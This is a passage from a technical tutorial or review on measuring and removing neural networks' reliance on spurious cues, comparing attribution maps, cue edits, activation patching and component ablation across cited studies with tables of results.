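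The theorem still allows attribution to work in some cases. If the network is linear, like the two-part network, attribution recovers its behavior exactly. The plain gradient measures the response to tiny changes, so for small enough edits it can reliably separate networks that respond from those that barely do. This does not extend to edits as large as replacing a forest with the sea.

The tester can also run the network many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. For a watermark of ten pixels that vary independently, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the networks that respond to it, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A tester who can identify the watermark avoids most of those runs by editing it as a unit.

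### Maps highlight whatever stands out

A map can also light up on a cue that the network never learned to use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, making it a spurious cue. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. They report AUROC, here the probability that a random dog gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

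| Watermark in training | Tested with the cue correlated | Tested with the cue balanced | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the label | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Absent | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first row shows clear reliance on the watermark, with a drop of 13 points when the correlation disappears, and the second row shows almost none. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for both kinds of network. Clark and colleagues divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, but whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained at most 3%.

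The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The watermark also received much less weight in the maps when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would likely produce this drop, because the formula multiplies each pixel's score by its distance from the baseline.

Some of the attribution in the third row may be correct. Those networks were trained without watermarks, but their AUROC fell by 5 points when watermarks appeared mainly on dogs, so the watermarks did disrupt their scores, as any unfamiliar object might. A map cannot distinguish this disruption from a learned association, which is why a cue edit also needs a control network.

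### Testing maps on cues that nobody has named

The best-known test of whether attribution maps can detect spurious cues is *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds. In each task, they linked one class to a spurious cue, either a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

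They first had to establish which networks relied on a cue, and for that they used a cue edit. Their spurious score is

P(network predicts the cue's class after the cue is added | it predicted another class before)

This is a flip rate that counts only changes to one label. The study counted a network as reliant on the cue if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. These thresholds limit what the study can show about residual reliance. The two-part network with a = 5 would score 0 and count as normal, even though it relies on the cue.

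Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high. They used three measures:

- Known-cue detection compares a reliant network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. High is good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps of reliant and normal networks on images without the cue. High is bad, because someone looking at such images would see nothing unusual.
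- False alarm compares the maps of reliant and normal networks on images with the cue. High is bad, because the normal network would also look reliant.

The results for hand X-rays were typical:

| Method | Tag: known cue | Tag: concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known cue | Blur: concern | Blur: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
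| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals while computing the gradient. All four methods marked the tag in networks that relied on it, but none reliably marked the blur. This fits what Clark and colleagues later found, since a blurred background has few edges to highlight.

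The comparison with normal networks is more damaging, because their maps should not have marked the tag at all. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map of the tag for reliant networks and 0.76 for normal ones, so the tag stood out about equally well whether or not the network used it.

The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Values near 0.37 mean that reliant and normal networks had quite different maps even without the cue, which might be a useful warning. But two normal networks trained from different seeds might also have different maps, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the difference is due to reliance on the cue.

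Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance that spurious cues were possible. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warned | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warned |
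|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the rating of reliant networks from 4 to 3, which is still not a rejection. The only people who rejected reliant networks had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept the user names.

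### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They argue that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. As evidence, they report that, among artificial maps, those of pure noise scored 0.965 on known-cue detection, compared with 1.000 for ideal maps.

Their alternative is to train a classifier to look at a map and decide whether it came from a reliant network. For each cue they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes, using 70 of each to train the classifier and 30 of each to test it. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, with 0.5 as chance. With integrated gradients it was:

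| Cue | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (rendered objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.99 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even on images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. People could see no sign of a problem in the attribution maps for those images.

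So maps can carry a lot of information about reliance. But extracting it took 140 networks whose reliance on the same cue was already known, and a tester with such a collection could edit the cue instead. The classifier had learned from examples of the cue it was meant to detect, although the paper presents the method as a test for unknown cues. It may also have detected some other effect of training on altered images. The reliant networks depended strongly on their cues, so the result does not establish that the classifier would detect a small remaining reliance.

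A reference set can also help on a smaller scale. For classifiers that receive both an image and a text, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) checks whether either input's share of the attribution is unusual for that classifier. A marker added to images of digits raised the image's average share from 40% to 75%. The method flagged every image shortcut and 74% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms on the inputs tested. However, each group had at most 15 inputs, and the test included only shortcut cases in which the classifier had verifiably followed the shortcut. A cue that shifts the scores without deciding the answer would be harder to detect.

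### Training a network to have better maps

If attribution tracked reliance closely, training a network to put its attribution on the object should make it rely on the object. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They pasted images of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and linked the type of clothing to a colored patch, the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. One of their training methods penalized gradient attribution outside the object, and another rewarded attribution maps that matched the object's outline. A third added training images that showed only the object, without constraining the maps.

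They tested accuracy on images that carried the cue at random, so that it no longer predicted the label. These are the largest average gains for each approach, in percentage points:

| Training method | Share of attribution on the object | Accuracy with the cue assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the maps | up to +14 | at most +1.6 |
| Add object-only images | more modest | up to +4.8 |

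The accuracy gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method based on its accuracy on this same test. Adding object-only images worked best for patches and backgrounds, which they could remove without changing the clothing. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing.

The two-part picture suggests one way a map could improve while the network's behavior stays the same. Suppose the cue is always −1 or +1 in training, and the network's response to it becomes flat near both values but steep in between. The gradient with respect to the cue is then zero at every training image, so penalizing it has no further effect, but swapping the cue still shifts the score by 2b. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test for this shape, but they found that the improvement was strongest in gradient-based maps. It was weaker and less consistent in methods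 that cover parts of the image and observe the output.

They also describe training that did change the network. With a patch that matched the label 95% of the time, a combination of the methods raised accuracy on the object alone and lowered accuracy on the patch alone. The maps moved to the object too. But when they altered pixels in order of attribution, that order predicted the network's behavior less well than before. Their explanation is that the maps had moved further towards the object than the behavior had, and that the original maps had been more faithful because they marked the patch.

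An attribution map is especially weak evidence about a network that was trained to optimize its maps, just as a cue edit is weak evidence about a network that was trained to resist that edit.

### Concept scores as shortcut use grows

Most of these studies compare networks that rely heavily on a cue with networks that hardly rely on it. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, October 2026) varied the degree of reliance by adding a colored block, with a different color for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers trained a separate classifier at each level. The tasks were labeling photographs of faces and labeling photographs of objects and scenes.

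They then scored each classifier's use of real concepts, such as eyeglasses or blond hair. Their method finds the region that shows the concept, hides it and records the change in the predicted probability. As a classifier comes to depend on the block, its average concept score should fall. They compared this average with the gap between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on images with the block:

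| Method | Correlation, faces | Correlation, objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, three versions | −0.84 to 0.71 | −0.63 to −0.28 |

PCBM fits a simpler model to the classifier's predictions and reads the concept scores from its weights. Only Hide and Seek had a strong positive correlation on both datasets. (The table of results describes a comparison with the accuracy gap over all 11 levels, while the accompanying text refers to accuracy on clean images over four.)

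The successful method is a form of cue edit, applied to real concepts instead of the spurious cue. Its success therefore supports editing inputs more than reading maps. The experiment also measures reliance on the block only indirectly. In the two-part model, hiding real concepts would measure a but not b, so a network could have a high concept score and still rely a good deal on the block.

### Using a map to choose an edit

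Attribution maps are most useful for suggesting cues to test. False alarms do little harm here, because an edit can rule them out. If a map for a photo of a gull highlights the forest behind it, the tester can paste the gull onto several other backgrounds and measure how much the margin shifts. If the margin hardly moves, the map was probably responding to the edges of the trees.

Missing a cue is more serious, but a few precautions make it less likely. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue predicts. If forest backgrounds predict landbirds, a map for the landbird class may therefore reveal more about the forest cue than a map for the waterbird class. A patch that matches the baseline can disappear from the map, so it helps to use at least two baselines, such as black and white. Maps from a network trained without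 the correlation can help show which bright regions are merely conspicuous.

A dark region on an attribution map is not evidence that the network ignores that region. The score may be zero because the cue matches the baseline, because the network's response rises and then falls back between the baseline and the input, or because the method credited another feature. A cue such as a blur or a tint may have no distinct region to mark. Attribution to internal components has a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that it could locate an inserted signal fairly well but did little better than chance at locating a deleted one. Anyone who claims that a network has fully replaced a named cue therefore has to test this by editing the cue, even if the map looks clean.

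## Finding and ablating the components that carry the cue

A cue edit measures how strongly the output depends on the cue, but it doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible. If changing the background behind a gull from sea to forest shifts the margin by 2.2, some internal components must carry that change from the pixels to the scores. A tester who finds them may be able to disable them without retraining the network. Anyone who claims that a mechanism has been removed also needs to examine these components, because the claim is about the network's internal pathways.

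### The procedure

The tester first chooses the unit to look for. It can be a single neuron, which in a convolutional network usually means a channel, the output of one filter across the whole image. In a transformer it can be an attention head, a part that moves information between positions in the input, such as words or patches of an image. It can also be a whole layer, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. The rest of the procedure is the same for all of them:

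1. Make pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue, such as the same gull over the sea and over a forest. Keep some pairs aside for the final test.
2. Run the network on both inputs of a pair and save the activity of every unit.
3. Run the sea image again, but replace one unit's activity with its activity from the forest image. Record how far the margin moves. Repeat this for each unit and each pair.
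4. Rank the units by how much of the cue's effect they recreate.
5. Ablate the highest-ranked units together, then repeat the cue edit on the pairs kept aside.
6. Do the same with many random sets of the same number of units, drawn from the same layers.

Steps 2 and 3 are activation patching. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) calls the three runs clean, corrupted and patched. The result for each unit is

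share recreated = (shift in margin when only the unit's activity changes) / (shift in margin when the cue in the input changes)

Suppose three heads carry the background in the two-part network with b = 1.11, contributing 0.60, 0.40 and 0.11. Swapping the background shifts the margin by 2.22. Patching the first head alone shifts it by 1.20, or 54% of the effect. Patching only the second head produces 36% of the effect, and patching only the third produces 10%.

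*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that patching requires a separate run of the network for each unit. A transformer with 144 heads therefore needs 144 patched runs per pair. The results depend on the choice of pairs, the size of the unit and the measure of output, according to methodological work that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reviews. For example, a head that carries the difference between sea and forest may contribute nothing to the difference between a lake and a bamboo grove.

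The random sets serve as a control because ablating any components damages a network, and that damage alone can weaken the cue's effect. If 30 of 100 random sets weaken the effect as much as the chosen set does, the ablation does not show that the chosen set carries the cue.

### How much of the cue's effect remains

The most useful result of step 5 is a ratio:

remaining effect = (shift in margin under the cue edit, ablated network) / (shift in margin under the same edit, intact network)

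A ratio of 100% means the ablation did not change the cue's effect, and 0% means it removed the effect on the tested pairs. The shift should be signed, with movement towards the new cue's label counted as positive, so that a negative ratio means the ablation reversed the effect.

The ratio needs to be reported with core accuracy (accuracy on inputs with a neutral cue), because ablating everything reduces the remaining effect to 0% but leaves the network useless. Even adding core accuracy isn't quite enough. The table shows the results of three ablations on the two-part network whose core strength has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

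| What the ablation removes | Remaining effect | Core accuracy | Average core margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99.4% | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 80% of the cue's contribution, 10% of the core's | 20% | 99.4% | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| Half of both contributions | 50% | 99.4% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Everything | 0% | Chance | 0 | – |

Removing half of both the cue's and the core feature's contributions halves every score. The remaining effect falls to 50%, but the network gives the same labels and the cue is as strong relative to the core feature as before. The tester should also report the average core margin, because its drop by half shows that the ablation weakened the core feature too.

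In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched a vision transformer's 144 heads for any that read the text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays. They looked for unusually concentrated attention and found a head that, in one image, put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch containing the text. The head favored the corner in 123 of 200 images. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in those 123 images and hardly changed in the other 77.

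They then ablated the same head in a transformer that had been fine-tuned (trained further) to diagnose chest X-rays:

| Heads ablated | Labels changed, images where the head favored the corner | Labels changed, other images |
|---|---|---|
| The one head | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| That head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network carries the text redundantly, in more heads than they had found. But they measured only whether painting over the text changed the head's attention, not whether it changed the diagnosis, so there may have been no effect for ablation to remove. They had also found the head in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which could not yet have learned to use hospital text for diagnosis. Running the diagnostic classifier on the original and painted-over images would have distinguished a redundant cue from an unused one.

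### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation removes a set of components to test whether the cue's effect depends on them. If the effect weakens, the set is necessary for at least part of it. Patching tests sufficiency by copying the set's activity from an input with the cue into the network's run on an input without it. The set is sufficient for whatever part of the effect this recreates.

In the example with three heads, the two measures give the same information. Patching the first two heads together recreates 90% of the effect, and ablating them leaves 10%. The two figures add up to 100% because the network simply adds the heads' contributions. They need not do so otherwise. Suppose two heads each output 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and ablation sets a head to 0:

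| How the network combines the two heads | Share recreated by inserting one | Effect remaining after ablating one |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 50% | 50% |
| Takes the larger | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the smaller | 0% | 0% |

When the network takes the larger of the two heads' values, either head is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a tester who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. When it takes the smaller value, both heads are necessary, so a tester who only inserted activity into one head at a time would miss them.

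Such interactions occur in language models. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports 185 tests in GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. In 171 of them, the predicted interaction between two sites was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when the experimenters patched both sites together than when they patched one at a time. Testing the top-ranked units as a set as well as singly is therefore worth the extra runs.

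Some searches stop at a fixed level of sufficiency. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) ranks components and looks for the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the network's preference for the correct answer, with all other components frozen. This is a reasonable way to explain how a network does a task, but a weak standard for claiming that a cue is gone, since the remaining 10% may include everything the cue contributes.

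### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) searched for the components that carry a planted cue. They used the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added actors' names to the training reviews so that a name predicted the label. An actor's name is a convenient cue because it is easy to insert and the rest of the review still determines the correct answer.

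The names were planted in only 72 of 24,862 reviews, or 0.3% (the paper also prints the rate as 0.03%, which doesn't match these counts). Even so, accuracy was 33 percentage points lower when the name pointed to the wrong label.

The two-part model may explain how such a rare cue became so strong. Reviews without the name don't affect b, so the best b depends on how consistently the name accompanies one label, not on how many reviews contain it. Rarity only makes b slower to learn. The 72 reviews that contain the name include few or no exceptions, so very little in the training data would keep b small.

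Patching pointed to a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation. This circuit consisted of the first MLP layer and several late attention heads. An MLP layer processes each position in the text separately, so the first one can turn the name into a signal that the late heads then use. Eshuijs and colleagues found that these heads pushed the classifier towards a label before it had processed the whole review. They used this finding to build a detection method that traces the heads' early push towards a label back to particular words.

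Inserting the circuit's activity recreated 57% of the name's effect in one class and 69% in the other, which is evidence that the circuit is sufficient to produce that much of the effect. The source of the remaining 43% and 31% has not been located. It could be other components that each contribute a little, or interactions that appear only when the circuit and something outside it change together.

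Eshuijs and colleagues also disabled the heads that responded to the names. This reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, so the heads are necessary for part of the effect as well. They are a better target than the first MLP layer. That layer processes every word of the review, so disabling it would probably impair how the classifier processes sentiment as well as names.

The figures of 57% and 69% give the share of the effect that disabling the circuit would remove only if the network adds the contributions of its components. The tester has to check this by inserting the names again with the circuit disabled. Even if it holds, much of the effect remains. If an ablation removed 60% of the cue's contribution and nothing else in the two-part network with varying core strength, swapping the cue would still shift the margin by 0.9, compared with 2.2 before. The flip rate would fall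 from 2.5% to 0.8%, which slightly overstates the improvement. With a tolerance of 0.5, the tester still could not claim full replacement. They also could not claim mechanism removal, because some pathways have not been located.

### Pruning neurons that respond to the cue

In Qiu and colleagues' toy tasks, the hidden neurons split into separate groups for the cue and the core feature. If neurons in image classifiers split the same way, a tester could remove the cue by pruning its group, or permanently setting those neurons to zero.

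*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) tested this on the outputs of pretrained networks. The experimenters scored each neuron by whether it responded mostly to the object or the background, then trained a linear classifier on only the most object-focused neurons. With a ResNet-50, keeping the best 50 neurons significantly improved worst-group accuracy, and keeping 260 still improved it somewhat. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the same selection made results worse, probably because its individual neurons respond to both the object and the background, so no choice of neurons separates the two.

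Le and colleagues (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, found a similar difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. They used an attribution method to give each neuron a spurious score, which estimates how much the neuron depends on the cue. They found no clear cue neurons in the vision transformers, and although some neurons in the convolutional networks had high scores, removing them accomplished little.

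Their test used photographs of skin lesions, in which colored patches beside the lesion are a spurious cue for "benign". Pruning every neuron with a score above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Le and colleagues also compared accuracy on malignant lesions with and without an inserted patch, which is a cue edit, so the remaining effect can be calculated:

| Network | Accuracy lost when the patch is added | Remaining effect |
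|---|---|---|
| Intact | 20 points | 100% |
| High-scoring neurons pruned | 19 points | 95% |
| Learned mask applied | 4 points | 20% |

Pruning the neurons that looked most like cue neurons barely reduced the effect. A neuron's score describes what the neuron responds to, not how much the output depends on it, and neurons with middling scores may together carry most of the cue.

The learned mask selects a subnetwork through training rather than by scoring neurons one at a time. It removed most of the effect, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, which shows that it also damaged the core feature.

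The fall from 20 points to 4 might be partly an artifact of the weaker core, because the same cue strength lowers accuracy by different amounts at different core strengths. The normal model of core strength gives a rough check. In that model, a drop from 57% to 37% corresponds to a cue contribution of 0.51 standard deviations, and a drop from 49% to 45% corresponds to 0.10. The second contribution is 20% of the first, the same ratio as 4 points to 20, so the mask does seem to have weakened the cue itself.

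Le and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 73% for PruSC, a method that extracts such a subnetwork. The masked network's accuracy on malignant lesions with an inserted patch was much lower, at 45%. The two tests evidently measure different things, and the worst-group figure alone would give too favorable a picture.

### Neurons that store the exceptions

A few neurons can strongly affect accuracy on conflict inputs without carrying the cue. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and zeroed the few channels with the largest weights or gradients. Zeroing as few as two lowered training accuracy on a conflict group by up to 12 percentage points, while accuracy on the groups where bird and background agree changed by at most about 2 points.

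The direction of the change shows that these are not cue channels. A component that carries the background pushes conflict inputs towards the wrong label, so removing it should raise accuracy on them. Removing these channels lowered it on the training images, while accuracy on test images usually changed less:

| Channels removed (largest weights) | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
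|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

The figures are the sizes of the changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The contrast between training and test is clear for waterbirds on land, but for landbirds on water it disappears once two or three channels are removed. You and colleagues interpret the channels as storing individual training examples. On that reading, the image network memorizes its exceptions, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did using noise.

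Memorization explains only part of the network's failure on conflict inputs. On training images, the network correctly classified 97% of landbirds on land but only 48% of landbirds on water, a difference of 49 points. Its accuracy on new images of landbirds on water was 36%, 12 points lower than on the training images. Reliance on the background probably explains most of the 49-point difference, but You and colleagues did not report a cue edit, which would have measured that reliance. They also did not compare their channels with random sets of the same size.

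Their repair does not locate the cue either. They fine-tuned the network to match the activity of a copy with the top 0.01% of neurons set to zero, while also training it with a loss on the labels. With squared error as the label loss, worst-group accuracy rose 16.9 points, from 64.0% to 80.9%. With cross-entropy, it rose 7.3 points. In the two-part model, using the cue no longer lowers the squared error once the core feature is fully learned, which may explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because giving squared error much more weight made the result worse than no fine-tuning.

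### Separating mixed neurons with sparse autoencoders

If single neurons mix the cue with the core feature, the tester can train a sparse autoencoder to look for units that may separate them. This small network learns to encode a layer's activity in many new units, only a few of which are active at a time, and to reconstruct the original activity from them. Each new unit corresponds to a direction in the layer, which ideally represents one recognizable thing, such as a forest.

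Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to the layer just before the final scores. They took a few images from each group and calculated how strongly each new unit's activity correlated with the presence of the cue. They set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, reconstructed the layer's activity, and passed it to the unchanged last layer. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three seeds:

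| Network and task | Original | 25 labeled images per group | 200 labeled images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 50.3% |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | 38.6% | 52.8% | 58.9% |

The gains for ResNet-50 are large, and its average accuracy on Waterbirds also rose, from 82.7% to about 91%. AlexNet improved but still performed poorly. For ResNet-50, just 25 labeled images per group were enough to find the units.

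It's less certain that the gains came from removing the cue. Accuracy rose sharply when Ahsan and colleagues muted a small share of the units, then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They take this as a sign that the method cleanly separates the cue from the core feature, but it also means that the choice of units made little difference over a very wide range. Some of the initial gain could have come from the reconstruction, which is never exact and replaces the layer's activity on every input. Two controls would settle the matter, one that reconstructs the activity with nothing muted and one that mutes a random 1% of the units. Ahsan and colleagues report neither, nor do they report the effect of swapping the background before and after muting, so the background's remaining effect is unknown.

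Both controls appear in related work on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a bird without further training by checking whether "a photo of a waterbird" or "a photo of a landbird" fits the image better. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) divides CLIP's final description of an image into 50 directions, then compares the original description with one reconstructed from all 50 and one reconstructed without the background directions. Removing those directions improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%, while full reconstruction left average accuracy about the same.

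In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared suppressing background units with suppressing random ones. On Waterbirds, suppressing background units raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 36.6% at the best layer, while suppressing random units left it near 22.4%, so the choice of units mattered. The best-layer result probably overstates the gain somewhat, because picking the maximum over many layers favors lucky ones. Even 36.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

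### Ablating attention heads in CLIP

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, looked for the attention heads that carry the cue. CLIP's representation of an image is a sum of contributions from its layers and heads, so they could calculate how much each head directly favored one label over the other. They then compared the conflict images that CLIP misclassified with those it got right. Heads that carry the cue should account for more of the decision when CLIP is wrong, and heads that recognize the bird should account for more when it is right.

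They replaced the activity of the cue heads with its average over the dataset. Separately, they strengthened the bird heads by amplifying the part of their activity that matched descriptions of waterbirds and landbirds. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three sizes of CLIP:

| Intervention | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Ablate the cue heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
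| Strengthen the bird heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Do both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Do both, using random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Intervening on random heads made results worse in all three networks, so the search had found heads that matter. The control for the second row is not exact, because it combined ablation with strengthening, and strengthening the wrong heads may have caused most of the harm.

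In the third row, strengthening the bird heads while leaving every cue head intact raised worst-group accuracy more than ablating the cue heads did. A gain in worst-group accuracy, like one in conflict accuracy, may therefore reflect a stronger core feature instead of a weaker cue. Most of these image studies report little besides worst-group accuracy. Pasting each bird onto both backgrounds, before and after the ablation, would distinguish the two explanations with very little extra work.

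To learn what the ablated heads had been doing, Yeo and colleagues changed the task to naming the background and searched again. They found different heads, and ablating these damaged CLIP's recognition of backgrounds much more than ablating the original heads did. They conclude that the original heads linked the background to a kind of bird, while other heads recognized the background itself. For gender and occupation, in a second set of images, the two searches found the same heads, so a tester can't count on this separation. Where it exists, ablating the linking heads weakens the cue's influence on the label, but a probe can still easily read the background.

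## How ablation results can mislead

Ablating a component that carries the cue can leave the cue's effect unchanged, and ablating one that doesn't carry it can make the effect seem to shrink. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from language models doing other tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for the film-review circuit is one of the few cases where researchers were trying to remove a shortcut. The errors arise from how networks combine their components, so they probably affect shortcut removal too, but nobody has established how much.

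### Choosing a replacement value

To ablate a component, the tester replaces its activity with another value, usually zero, the component's average activity over a set of inputs, or its activity on a different input (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

Suppose one unit in a Waterbirds network has an activity of 6 on land backgrounds and 4 on water backgrounds, and the network adds this activity to the landbird score. The unit's cue signal is the difference of 2. The rest of the network offsets the unit's usual activity of about 5, which acts as a constant.

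Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Pair each input with a partner that differs only in the property of interest, here the same bird on the other background. Let m be the midpoint of the unit's two activities, and let Δ be its activity on the partner minus its activity on the original. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

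A dose of +1 leaves the activity as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. For the unit in the example:

| Replacement | Value | Dose, bird over land | Dose, bird over water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Average over the training images | 5.48 | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| Average over balanced images | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled from balanced images | 4 or 6 | −1 or +1 | +1 or −1 |

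Setting the unit to zero does far more than remove the cue. It pushes the unit five times as far past the midpoint as a real water background would, and lowers the landbird score by 4 to 6 points on every image. The network then labels many landbirds "waterbird", so a tester who judged the unit by the lost accuracy would overstate its importance. The flip rate can understate how much the network relies on the cue, because swapping the background changes few labels if nearly every answer is already "waterbird".

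The average over the training images is also slightly off, because 74% of those images have a land background. Using balanced images avoids this. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing a component's output removes both its average and the variation around that average, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. For that reason, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls averaging the conservative choice. But an average can still be a value that no real input produces. For some pairs in the data of Ahmad and colleagues, using the average amounted to a dose of magnitude 5.1, because the two activities were so close that even a small offset was many times their difference.

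Resampling keeps a unit's activation within its usual range, but it may produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs, such as one unit signaling water while all the others signal land. The donor image that supplies the new activation is also chosen at random. When measuring the remaining effect of the background, the tester should use the same donor for both versions of a bird, or the difference between two donors will look like an effect of the background.

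If a network only added up its components' outputs, replacing a component with any constant would give the same remaining effect, because the constant cancels when the tester compares the two backgrounds. One reason real networks differ is normalization, which divides the activity by its overall size. Removing a component usually reduces that size, so normalization amplifies everything that is left. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) checked this for one attention head on the 2% of words or word pieces where it contributed most to the right answer. The overall size shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with averaging and 100% with zeroing. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the score of the right answer even though the head had been supporting it.

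This amplification makes the remaining effect of the cue look too large. The average core margin usually grows too, which is a sign of the problem. The tester can check for it by repeating the ablation with the normalization factor fixed at its original value.

The replacement value matters most when the tester keeps only the suspected circuit and replaces everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results for removing a circuit varied by at most seven percentage points between zeroing, averaging and resampling. Keeping only the circuit preserved 33% of predictions with zeroing, 5% with averaging and 3% with resampling. Someone who reported only the zeroing result would credit the circuit with far more of the behavior than the other two results support.

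### Redundant carriers

Suppose two paths, A and B, each carry a cue signal of 1, and the output is min(1, A + B), so it can't exceed 1.

| Ablated | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

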